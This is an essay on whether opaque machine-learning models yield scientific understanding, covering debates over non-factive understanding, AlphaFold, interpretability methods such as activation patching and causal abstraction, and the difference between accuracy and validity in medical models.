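Chirimuuta thinks the older models, although false, give more understanding than the accurate ones. She concludes that understanding can't simply mean believing true explanations. Philosophers call this view "non-factive". Its defenders point out that a perfect copy of the brain would be as hard to comprehend as the brain itself, so scientists have to simplify and distort. Opponents such as Kareem Khalifa hold that understanding requires explanations that are at least approximately true.

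The non-factive view is right that scientists need simplifications, but its test of intelligibility is too easy to pass. An astronomer who used epicycles could see without calculating why Mars should sometimes move backwards. His model was intelligible by de Regt's criterion, yet he was wrong about the cause.

It seems better to allow a false assumption only where it makes no difference to the question. The population vector algorithm falsely assumes that neurons' preferred directions are evenly spread. This does little harm when the question is how neural activity can steer a cursor, but it doesn't help to establish whether these neurons represent direction at all, which some neuroscientists, including Shenoy, have doubted.

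### Replies from Crook and Kästner and from Sullivan

Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, agree that complicated models are harder to understand but deny the second premise, that a model has to be intelligible to give us understanding of its subject. Scientists want to understand the brain, and a model is only a means to that. On their account, a person understands something to the extent that she can roughly predict it without exact calculation, answer a broad range of questions about it, and intervene on it or at least say how one could.

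In Crook and Kästner's example, five factors determine an outcome. Bob's model adds up two of the factors, and he uses it perfectly. Alice's model includes all five with different weights, but she forgets one factor and sometimes mixes up the weights. To use invented numbers, suppose the outcome is 0.8a + 0.9b + 0.7c + 0.2d + 0.3e, and the factors a to e are 2, 1, 5, 3 and 1. The true outcome is 6.9. Bob adds a and b and gets 3. Alice leaves out e and swaps the weights on a and b, but still gets 6.7. Crook and Kästner conclude that Alice understands the phenomenon better, although Bob understands his model better.

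The example shows that partly understanding a good model can be worth more than fully understanding a bad one. But Alice knows which factors matter and roughly how much, which the user of an opaque network doesn't. If Alice had typed five numbers into a sealed machine and read out 6.9, she would have made a perfect prediction without understanding anything.

Their example from research on working memory is more convincing. Kozachkov and colleagues trained networks to hold items in memory over a delay. Some of the networks had connections that changed briefly with use, as real synapses do, and others didn't. Both kinds coped with distractions, but those with changing connections performed better than the others after losing some connections, and their activity was more like that of the prefrontal cortex. By comparing the two kinds, the researchers learned what the changing connections do without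 having to trace how any one network stored an item. This gave them a hypothesis about the brain that others can test.

Crook and Kästner also distinguish two sources of opacity. Training a network doesn't supply an explanation of it, and any explanation that researchers find may not be simple. They think analysis can often supply the missing explanation, and cite a group of curve detectors in an image network. The group has more than 50,000 parameters, but researchers could describe how it works in a few sentences. Crook and Kästner accept that some explanations won't be simple, but don't see why an explanation of the brain should be.

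The philosopher Emily Sullivan also denies the second premise, but for a different reason. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* she argues that the usual obstacle to understanding is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it models. Dermatologists already know that the appearance of a mole is evidence of cancer, so a network that detects melanoma from photographs has outside support. A network that predicts sexual orientation from photographs of faces may be equally opaque, but it has much less support, because nobody has established that faces differ by sexual orientation for any relevant reason.

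Sullivan's point explains why transparency didn't help with the letter-counting model, since nothing connected letters to the auditory cortex. It also fits Genkin and Engel's simulated neurons, because a researcher could look at a fitted landscape and still not know which of its hills and valleys were spurious.

But Sullivan may underestimate how much opacity adds to link uncertainty. Dermatologists often place a ruler beside a mole that worries them, and in 2018 Narla and colleagues reported that their skin-cancer network was more likely to classify a mole as malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. The general link between appearance and cancer was sound, but the network was partly relying on the ruler. So although opacity doesn't rule out understanding, contrary to Chirimuuta's second premise, it makes it harder to check whether a model is a sound basis for it.

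### Understanding as compression

Physicists often equate understanding something with reducing it to a few simple principles. This view, set out in the World Economic Forum's *What does artificial intelligence mean for the future of science?* (2018), is close to Kitcher's account of explanation as unification. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, applies it to the brain in The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* He describes a theory as a short description of a much larger set of observations. Because it is short, we can hold it in our heads and simulate it, and he thinks this ability produces the feeling of understanding.

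His model case is Hodgkin and Huxley's account of the nerve impulse, which has four changing quantities. The main equation is:

C·dV/dt = I − gNa·m³h·(V − ENa) − gK·n⁴·(V − EK) − gL·(V − EL)

V is the voltage across the cell's membrane, C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and I is any current from outside. The other three terms are currents of sodium, potassium and a small leak. Each g is the maximum conductance for that current, and each E is the voltage at which the current stops. The quantities m, h and n vary between 0 and 1 with the voltage. A rise in m lets sodium flow in, a fall in h shuts the sodium current off again, and a rise in n lets potassium flow out.

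At rest m is about 0.05, so m³ is about 0.0001. If a small current raises the voltage, m rises quickly. At m = 0.9, m³ is 0.73, nearly 6,000 times its resting value. Sodium rushes in and raises the voltage further, which raises m again, so the voltage shoots up. Meanwhile h slowly falls, which stops the sodium, and n slowly rises, which lets potassium out, so the voltage drops. Someone who has followed this can correctly predict, without solving the equation, that a drug that blocks the potassium current will make the impulse last longer.

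This model would satisfy de Regt's criterion and most of Crook and Kästner's. But Hodgkin and Huxley warned in 1952 that the success of their equations was not evidence for the mechanism they had in mind when choosing them. This fits Craver's view that the model is only a sketch of a mechanism.

Zador argues that compressed theories also carry over to new subjects, as Newton's law covers planets, falling apples and tides, but another of his examples shows that this can mislead. Psychologists developed the drift-diffusion model to explain choices. It describes a decision as evidence building up to a threshold. Zador says the model also came to explain why neurons in the parietal area LIP gradually increase their firing before a choice. The model describes this activity well, but the experiments that silenced LIP leave it uncertain whether the activity helps to make the decision.

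Compression alone can't be enough for understanding. One of the wrong formulas for gravity that Vafa's group extracted from their transformer is about as short as Newton's. A description can also be short relative to its subject and still be too long for a person to grasp. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, has about 93 million parameters and has produced more than 200 million structures, each of which takes hundreds or thousands of numbers to describe. The model is far smaller than its output, but nobody can simulate 93 million parameters in their head.

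### Whether AlphaFold explains anything

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and AlphaFold predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. Zador writes in The Transmitter that AlphaFold "replaces the step where understanding would have happened".

AlphaFold arguably explains more than this. It compares a protein's sequence with related sequences from other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often goes with a compensating change in the other, so positions that vary together are probably close. AlphaFold is learning from correlations, but physical contact produces them. An essay by FirstPrinciples claims, with little evidence, that AlphaFold has in effect internalised patterns that emerge from the physics and chemistry of molecules.

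James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov provided better evidence in 2022. They gave AlphaFold candidate shapes for a protein but no related sequences, and its confidence predicted well which candidates were close to the real shape. They concluded that AlphaFold had learned an approximation of the energy function that determines how proteins fold. If they are right, AlphaFold learned part of the reason for a protein's shape from recorded examples, which counts against the claim that this is impossible.

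Other tests suggest that AlphaFold learned this only partly. AlphaFold 3, a later version, also predicts where smaller molecules attach to proteins. In 2025 Matthew Masters and colleagues took a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, and swapped the amino acids that hold the ATP in place for glycine, which can barely hold it. AlphaFold 3 still put the ATP in the same place, which counts against the model by Woodward's standard. AlphaFold also predicts a protein's final shape but not the steps by which it folds, so it doesn't describe the mechanism that Craver would ask for.

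AlphaFold therefore explains folding only in part, and its users can't easily interpret the part it has learned. But it can still help them understand other things. For example, if a predicted structure shows that a mutation lies where an enzyme binds its target, a biologist has a possible reason why the mutation disables the enzyme, and she can test it. This is the kind of understanding through a model that Crook and Kästner have in mind.

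### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, tested whether people can learn directly from an opaque system. Grace Huckins describes Kim's work in *The Prediction Revolution*, a book due out in December 2026. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises an excerpt published in MIT Technology Review. Kim set out to teach people some of what a network had learned, rather than describe the whole network. She borrowed an idea from teaching, the "zone of proximal development", the range of things a student can learn with help but not yet alone.

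The network was AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. Kim, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in its internal activity that seemed new to human players. According to the Russian news site 72news.ru, they first checked that each concept was teachable by trying it on a weaker network. Four top grandmasters, who were given no verbal explanation of the concepts, then solved puzzles that each illustrated one of them, studied the moves AlphaZero preferred in those positions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

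All four players did better on the later puzzles, and their comments suggested that they had partly grasped the ideas behind the moves. This is direct evidence that an opaque model can teach experts something, but it is limited because only four players took part and some of the improvement may have come from practice with unusual positions. A comparison with players who studied positions of equal difficulty chosen in some other way would help to show how much came from practice. Players can also learn to find a move without being able to say why it works, and Newsroom America reports that it is hard to judge how complete these players' understanding was.

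Sullivan's problem also doesn't arise in chess, because the rules are fully known and a concept is good if it helps to win, so nobody needs further evidence that AlphaZero's concepts apply to chess. But a concept from a network trained on brain recordings might describe the network and not the brain. Huckins adds that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and that scientists would probably be unhappy with a method they couldn't explain to colleagues.

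### The debate in physics

Huckins's excerpt is mainly about physics. Mario Krenn, who studies the use of artificial intelligence in physics at the University of Tübingen, told her that computers will probably soon produce solutions that physicists can't understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and considers it unacceptable, because physicists aim to understand everything from first principles. But he thinks new tools, perhaps also based on artificial intelligence, could break such solutions into pieces that people can manage.

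In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) consider an oracle that correctly predicts every particle physics experiment and every chemical reaction. They argue that it would transform science but leave scientists unsatisfied, because they would want to know how it made its predictions. They also propose testing whether a machine understands something by checking whether it can pass that understanding on to a human expert. Kim's chess study comes close to such a test.

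Zador doubts that the public shares this dissatisfaction. The US National Endowment for the Arts has an annual budget of around $200 million, while the main agencies for medical research and basic science together have more than $50 billion. He infers that society pays for science because it is useful, not because understanding is beautiful. According to the Living Library's description of Huckins's book, which raises the same question, predictive systems have already helped to design possible drugs and restore speech to paralysed people. Prediction may be enough for these purposes, as long as people use a system in conditions similar to those in which it learned. If the conditions change, someone has to work out whether the predictions still hold, which is easier for a person who understands the subject.

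Some results that look incomprehensible can be understood with time. Rana Adhikari, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, works on detectors of gravitational waves, the ripples in space that colliding black holes produce. A computer program proposed a detector with an extra ring, kilometres long, for the light to circulate in. His team took months to understand that the design would work because it used a little-known, decades-old theoretical idea for reducing quantum noise. "Humans can start learning from these solutions," he told Quanta Magazine in 2025. The physicists could examine the proposed arrangement of mirrors and lasers piece by piece using laws they already knew, which users of a trained network often cannot do.

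## Tracing causes inside a trained model

A trained network seems the ideal subject for finding causes. Neuroscientists can record only a fraction of the brain's neurons, and when they stimulate one area the effects spread to others. With a network's parameters, a researcher can read the value of every unit and set any unit to a new value while leaving the rest alone. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) ask readers to imagine having this access to a brain, then point out that researchers already have it for artificial networks, where the only limit is how much computing their methods need.

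This access even lets researchers answer questions that experiments on people leave open. A drug trial can't show whether a patient who took the drug and improved would have improved without it, because nobody can observe the same patient with and without the drug over the same period. But a researcher can run a network twice on the same input, changing one internal value the second time, and compare the outputs. Causal tracing uses such changes to find which internal parts produce a given output.

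### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an internal value from one run of a network into another. A common test sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which most people would complete with "Mary". GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, does the same. It has 144 attention heads, components that carry information from one word's position to another's. To find out which of them matter here, a researcher can proceed as follows:

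1. Run the sentence and note that the network predicts "Mary".
2. Run a second sentence that differs only in having "Mary gave a drink to" at the end. The network now predicts "John". Save the output of every head.
3. Run the first sentence again, but replace one head's output with the value saved from the second.
4. Measure how far the prediction moves from "Mary" towards "John", then repeat for the other heads.

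Wang and colleagues used a version of this method in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) and found a circuit of 26 heads. Some detect which name occurs twice, others reduce attention to that name, and others copy the remaining name to the output. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all other heads with average values, the circuit kept 87 per cent of the network's preference for the right name.

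The second sentence determines what patching can find. Both sentences above should continue with a name, so a head that signals that a name comes next has the same output in both. Copying that output from one to the other changes nothing, even if the network depends on it.

### Causal abstraction

Patching shows which parts of a network affect its output, but not what those parts compute. In causal abstraction, a researcher guesses which algorithm the network implements, then changes corresponding parts of the network and the algorithm and checks whether both respond the same way.

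Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a task from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of shapes and has to say whether the two pairs show the same relation, meaning that the shapes match in both pairs or differ in both. The answer is yes for circle–circle and star–star, or for circle–star and star–circle. People and chimpanzees can learn to do this, but pigeons have not succeeded. An obvious algorithm checks whether the shapes in each pair match, then returns yes if the two results agree.

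A simplified version of one of their networks codes a circle as 0 and a star as 1. For the first pair of shapes, x1 and x2, it has two units, a = max(0, x1 − x2) and b = max(0, x2 − x1), which are both 0 if the shapes match. Units c and d do the same for the second pair. The output is the absolute difference between a + b and c + d, where 0 means yes. The hypothesis is that a and b together encode the algorithm's first result.

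To test it, the researcher runs circle–circle, star–star. All four units are 0, so the answer is yes. She then runs circle–star, star–star, which gives a = 0 and b = 1, and copies those two values into the first run. The output becomes 1, which means no. The equivalent change in the algorithm switches the first result from "match" to "differ" and leaves the second at "match", which also gives no. The 16 possible inputs form 256 ordered pairs to test. The network and the algorithm agree on all of them, so the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of tests in which they agree, is 100 per cent.

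Trained networks rarely keep each value in its own unit. If one unit holds p + q and another holds p − q, neither holds p, but half their sum does. When Geiger's group trained a network on the shapes task, they couldn't match the algorithm's results to particular sets of units until they applied a rotation, a linear map that mixes the units' values but preserves the distances between activation patterns. Some psychologists had argued that only a system built to manipulate symbols could learn such a task in a general way. This network learned it by reducing its prediction error, and by this test it performs the task with the algorithm those psychologists had proposed.

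The method also works on much larger networks. In 2023 Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues applied it to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, using the task of checking whether a price fell between two limits. They found that the model's behaviour matched an algorithm with just two yes-or-no variables, one for each limit.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph maps the steps that lead a neural network to one output. Researchers at the artificial intelligence company Anthropic published the method in 2025. They first trained millions of "features" that together imitate what parts of the network compute. Only a few features are active at a time, so a researcher can usually label one by looking at the text that activates it. For a given prompt, a program calculates how much each active feature adds to each later feature and to the output, then discards the weak links. The researchers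 check the graph by changing features in the original network.

The researchers applied a stand-in with 30 million features to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models. When they asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph had a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" and from there to "Austin". If the model uses this path, changing the state in the middle should change the answer. The researchers replaced the Texas features with California features taken from another prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence than a high score on questions about capitals, because a model that had memorised a list of cities and answers would have no intermediate "state" to change.

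Anthropic's researchers reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The stand-in model is an imperfect copy, and the method takes as given which words the attention heads attend to. The Dallas graph also had a weaker direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin", so more than one route led to the same answer.

### Two units that carry the same signal

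Redundancy is a problem for every method that works by removing parts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. A network's input X is either 0 or 1. Units A and B both copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. If a researcher silences A by setting it to 0, B still copies X, so the output does not change. The same happens if she silences only B. She might conclude that neither unit matters, but if she silences both, the output is always 0.

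She could instead look for the smallest circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour. "A alone" and "B alone" both do so perfectly, and they are equally small. Preferring simple explanations can't help her choose, because the two units are interchangeable. What helps is switching a unit on while the input is 0:

| | Output with nothing changed | Output with A set to 1 | Output with B set to 1 |
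|---|---|---|---|
| Actual network | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit "A alone" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit "B alone" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit "A and B" | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both units is correct in every column. Setting A to 1 is the same as patching in its value from a run with X = 1, so patching detects a cause that silencing misses. But the direction of the patch matters, because patching A's 0 into a run with X = 1 changes nothing while B is still on. If the output needed both units to be 1, switching one unit off would reveal its role, but switching one on would not.

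Real networks have this kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues silenced all the heads in GPT-2 small that normally copy the name to the output, the preference for the right name fell by only about 5 per cent, because backup heads did the copying instead. They found the backups through further interventions, as defenders of tracing would generally recommend, but it is hard to know which interventions to make. A network with 20 units has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets that a researcher could silence. If each test took a thousandth of a second, testing them all would take about 17 minutes, but with 40 units it would take about 35 years. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small have roughly 2 × 10⁴³ subsets.

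In 2024 Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that for many questions about circuits, such as finding the smallest sufficient one, no search, however clever, can be fast on every network unless some widely held conjectures in computer science are false. Under the same conjectures, for many of these questions no fast method can guarantee even a good approximation. These results concern the worst case, and a network trained on an orderly task may be much easier to search. The same paper proves that some more modest questions can be answered quickly. For example, a researcher can remove units one at a time until the output fails, which takes at most 20 tests for 20 units and leaves her with a sufficient circuit and a unit it can't do without. The circuit she finds can depend on the order of removal, though. In the two-unit network, she finds B alone if she removes A first, and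 A alone if she removes B first.

### The microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested how much complete access to a system helps researchers understand it. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and games consoles, and applied standard neuroscience methods to it while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Engineers know exactly how this chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check their results against that knowledge.

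In one experiment they disabled each transistor in turn. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on the three games, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three. Disabling one of a few hundred others affected only some of the games, and sometimes stopped just one. The transistors form simple circuits that do things such as adding two binary digits, and one game happened to depend on a circuit that another could do without. A neuroscientist might call a transistor whose loss stopped only Donkey Kong a "Donkey Kong transistor", but its function isn't specific to that game.

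Every result of the experiment correctly described the effect of an intervention. The misleading step was to conclude that a part's function is to run a particular game because the game fails without it. Some neuroscientists replied that a chip is a poor model of a brain and that a whole game is too crude a measure of behaviour. A better reply, from defenders of causal tracing, is that they no longer rely on breaking parts. Someone who suspected that a group of transistors was an adder could copy in the values from a different sum and check whether the result changed as addition requires. But she would first have to think of addition as a possibility, and *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) notes that nobody has a systematic way to choose which algorithms to test.

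A similar mistake can arise in research on language models. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues added random noise to a model's representation of a subject's name, such as "the Space Needle", so that the model no longer predicted that it was in Seattle. They then restored one internal value at a time to see which brought the answer back. Values in the middle layers had the largest effect, and the researchers could change the model's answer by editing weights there. This suggested that the model stored the fact in those layers. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found, across many facts, that the tracing results were almost no help in predicting which layer was best to edit. Edits often worked well in layers where tracing had found little effect.

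The tracing results can still be correct. Meng's restored values are evidence about where a network normally reads a fact, which is a separate question from where someone can overwrite it. But neither experiment supported the stronger conclusion that the network stores the fact at the traced location.

### Many algorithms in one small network

Even in a network small enough to search completely, more than one explanation may pass the standard tests. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two inputs, two layers of three units and one output to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps. One algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another checks whether the first input is 1 and the second 0, or the reverse.

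The researchers tried both common strategies for explaining the network. When they looked for parts of it that could do the whole job alone, they found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy. Each circuit had on average 535.8 consistent interpretations in terms of logical steps, or about 45,500 explanations in all. When they instead started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for matches, both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways. As the layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation.

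One reply is that this need not matter, because an engineer who wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that lets her do so. Physicists similarly use both Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics, which describe a system in different terms but make the same predictions. This reply is fair for engineering, but anyone who accepts it can no longer claim to have found *the* mechanism, which is what Craver and the other new mechanists want from an explanation.

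A defender of that claim can point out that XOR has only four inputs, so the network was hardly tested. Networks trained on several logical tasks at once did have fewer explanations, at least up to four tasks, just as data from a second hospital ruled out some explanations of why patients improved. Large language models do an enormous number of tasks, which may rule out more explanations, but they also have far more units in which to find them. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 perfect circuits in just the last few layers of a network that recognises handwritten digits, and they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why it would.

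### Any algorithm in any network

Causal abstraction needs a map from a network's units to an algorithm's variables. A rotation was enough in the shapes example, but the definition allows any reversible map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that with no restriction on the map, almost any network matches any algorithm that gives the same outputs.

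The proof relies on different inputs usually leaving a network in different internal states. A flexible enough map can therefore act like a lookup table, identifying the input from the state and assigning whatever value the algorithm's variable would have for that input. When the researcher changes that value, the reverse map finds an internal state from which the network will give the output the algorithm requires. The network and the algorithm then agree under every matched intervention, but this agreement comes from the map.

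Sutter and colleagues confirmed this using language models with random parameters. Such a model can't complete the sentence about Mary and John, yet with a flexible map it reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy for an algorithm that can. One remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations, for which the proof doesn't hold, but this assumes that networks encode information linearly, and some small networks don't.

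Geiger and colleagues defend the assumption for language models, noting that nobody has yet found a nonlinear encoding of a causal variable in a large pretrained one. They also argue that researchers should decide which maps to allow by how well the maps generalise and predict. This seems a promising test, because a map that works like a lookup table for known inputs should do worse on new ones. Sutter's results suggest that a map's simplicity may also be evidence that the network has learned the algorithm, since simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training progressed.

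*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) argues that linear maps can also mislead. Its thought experiment uses a language model that correctly writes "the key is" and "the keys are". One unit, n, controls the verb and is −1 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones. Another unit, g, registers gender but has no connection to anything later in the model. In this example, with invented values, g is −2 for "the man" and 2 for "the woman". A researcher patches the sum g + n from one sentence into the other and leaves the difference g − n unchanged.

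| | g | n | g + n | g − n | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The man" | −2 | −1 | −3 | −1 | is |
| "The woman" | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | is |
| "The man", with g + n from "the woman" | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | are |

The model never uses g, but changing "man" to "woman" along this direction still changes the verb from "is" to "are", because the patch moves half of the difference in g into n. This makes it look as if the model uses gender to choose the verb. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature and report finding such features in real language models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

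The invented case is easy to expose, because the unpatched model still writes "the woman is". In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described a harder case, in which the unused unit tracks the same property that drives the output, and the patch moves that unit's signal into a second unit that could affect the output but normally stays at a constant value. The model's ordinary behaviour then fits the researcher's explanation, and only the location is wrong. Wu and colleagues replied that using such a route isn't a mistake in itself, since the patch does let a researcher predict and control the output. They are right about control, but a route that is inactive in every ordinary run can't be the reason for an ordinary output. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even perfect agreement between a network and an algorithm doesn't by itself show where in the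 network each of the algorithm's variables is.

### Comparison with random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a scan of a dead salmon that seemed to show brain activity. Its basic remedy for such false findings is to run the same analysis on a system that can't contain the mechanism being studied. Neuroscientists rarely have such a system, but anyone can make one from a neural network by replacing its trained parameters with random numbers.

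The test compares a score from the trained network, such as the accuracy of a circuit or a probe, with the scores from many randomised copies. The p-value is (1 + the number of copies that score at least as well) / (1 + the number of copies). If none of 100 copies scores as well, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If five do, p is 6/101, or about 0.06, which misses the usual 0.05 threshold. Getting p below 0.05 requires at least 20 copies, because the lowest possible p is 1/20, or exactly 0.05, with 19 copies and 1/21 with 20.

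The paper applies the test to linear probes, the method that Liu and colleagues used on the orbit networks. In BERT, a language model from Google, probes could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance at every layer, but no layer did significantly better than randomised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers did significantly better than the randomised copies. In a third model, probes recovered the latitude and longitude of places from their names with an R-squared of about 0.45 before the network had processed the names, because the numbers that stand for each word already contained some geographic information. The last layers of the trained model still did significantly better than random ones, so training had added something.

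This test checks for evidence that training built a mechanism for extracting information. A trained layer that fails it may still contain the information, as the paper acknowledges, because even a random network can pass on information that was already in the words. A more serious limit is that an incomplete explanation can easily pass. In the two-unit example, "A alone" would be a better explanation than almost any random network.

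For that problem the paper recommends testing the network in more varied ways, mainly through further interventions, and reporting every explanation that fits the results instead of choosing one. Del Giudice similarly advises examining the whole set of good predictive models. Some researchers object that a network does implement one particular algorithm, and that their job is to find it. The paper accepts that they may be right but argues that they still need evidence to rule out the other algorithms. This seems correct, and they can get that evidence more easily than neuroscientists can, because they can intervene on a network as often as they like.

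### Explaining the model and explaining the world

*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) argues that even if researchers overcame all these difficulties and had a complete and correct trace of a very accurate model, the trace would not tell them how the world works. The model is reliable if its predictions match what happens, and the explanation is faithful if it matches the model. Neither requires the model to work in the same way as the thing it predicts.

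For example, a complete account of why the letter-counting model makes a prediction would mention only letters, but the patch of auditory cortex responds to speech sounds.

Oh and Jin's main example is a study by Alex DeGrave and colleagues (2021) of networks that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images. Tracing showed that they relied partly on the small markers that technicians place on an X-ray to show left and right. When the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the output changed far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images came from different sources, which used different markers. The networks lost about half their performance in new hospitals.

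The trace correctly explained why the networks gave their outputs, but it could not show that cloudy patches in the lungs were relevant to the disease and the markers were not. The researchers already knew this from medicine. When a network relies on a feature nobody understands, researchers may have no such knowledge.

Tests at new hospitals exposed the network's reliance on the markers, but they might never detect a shortcut that is present at every hospital, as the blue capsules were. If sick patients everywhere are positioned differently for X-rays, a network that relies on posture will predict as well as one that relies on the lungs. Telling the two networks apart requires a sick patient positioned like a healthy one. If the records contain no such patient, researchers have to create the case, for example by imaging everyone on a ward in the same position.

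Oh and Jin go further and consider a model that agrees with the world on every possible input. Two such models could have different internal structures, so faithful traces of them would describe different mechanisms, at most one of which would match the world's. A scientist with the right model would have a true belief about the mechanism only by luck, because her evidence would look just as good if she had the other one. On Woodward's account, such a model would still explain a good deal if its inputs included every variable that someone could change, because it would correctly predict what would happen under each intervention. It would fail to meet only Craver's further requirement, that an explanation describe the mechanism between input and output.

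One way to close the gap is to build some of the world's structure into the model, as Lemos and colleagues did when they gave their network the laws of motion. Oh and Jin accept that a trace of such a model can describe the real structure, but say the researchers put that structure there. Lemos and colleagues did supply the laws of motion, but the network learned the force law from the data. Even so, physicists knew the network had found the right force law because they could compare it with Newton's.

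*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that explanations of trained models can be useful in science if researchers state their limits and test them empirically. Oh and Jin largely agree. They accept that a trace can suggest how a phenomenon might work, provided that the suggestion fits established theory or can be tested. A trace of the X-ray network might suggest that posture is a sign of disease, or that the network is detecting posture instead of disease. Imaging a ward of patients in one fixed position would help to decide between these explanations, and further experiments on the network could not replace that test.

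## Why accuracy and validity are different grounds for trust

The usual reason for a doctor to rely on an X-ray network's output is that the network is accurate. Accuracy is how often the output matches the label, the answer on record for each case, such as "COVID-19" or "healthy". A network that matches the labels on 95 of 100 new X-rays is 95 per cent accurate on those X-rays, whatever the labels mean and however the network reached its answers.

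Validity is about what people conclude from the output and what they do with it. It comes in several kinds:

- Construct validity is whether the label stands for the thing people take it to mean.
- Internal validity is whether a causal claim is true of the cases that researchers studied.
- External validity is whether a result also holds for other people, places and times.

In 1955, the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea of construct validity for tests of attributes, such as anxiety, that nobody can observe directly. Researchers have no perfect measure of anxiety to compare a test with, so they have to check it against a network of relations that a theory of anxiety predicts. For example, scores should rise before an exam and fall after a sedative. If they don't, something is wrong with either the test or the theory.

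In 2004, Denny Borsboom and colleagues proposed a stricter definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. On this definition, a barometer measures air pressure, because pressure moves the needle, but it doesn't measure storms, however well it predicts them. Likewise, the functional MRI signal measures neural activity only to the extent that changes in that activity produce changes in the signal. This definition makes it clearer what validity is, but researchers who can't trace the causes often have only Cronbach and Meehl's kind of evidence for it.

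### When the label is a proxy

Suppose a health insurer offers extra care to its sickest members and uses medical costs to identify them. Two groups of members are equally ill. Members of the first group see a doctor whenever they need to and cost 10 units each. Members of the second live far from a clinic or can't take time off work, so they get less treatment and cost 6 units each. A model predicts every member's cost exactly, and the insurer enrols everyone with a predicted cost above 8. It therefore enrols everyone in the first group and nobody in the second.

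The model makes no errors, so testing it on held-out members can't reveal the problem. Cost is a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for the one people care about. It fails Borsboom's test as a measure of illness because access to care changes it while illness stays the same. Lowering the threshold to 5 would admit both groups, but also healthier people with good access whose costs fall between 5 and 8.

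In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found this mistake in a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The program predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But Black patients cost on average about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. As a result, at the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had about 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than White patients. Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those the program selected, and the researchers calculated that removing the disparity would have raised their share to 46.5 per cent.

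The researchers then trained new models on the same patients with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The program's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84 per cent. New York's regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum sold the program, and asked the company to show that the program did not discriminate or to stop using it.

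The program went wrong in the context it was built for, although *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning* (Watson, 2022) cites this case to warn that models can err in new contexts. The repair changed only the label, and the models still learned by fitting correlations. The new label has a milder form of the same defect, because people who rarely see a doctor have fewer of their illnesses on record.

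### Shortcuts that stop working in a new hospital

A model can also match a good label for a reason that doesn't hold elsewhere. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospital systems. About 34 per cent of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent of those from the National Institutes of Health. A network could identify almost perfectly which of the two an X-ray came from.

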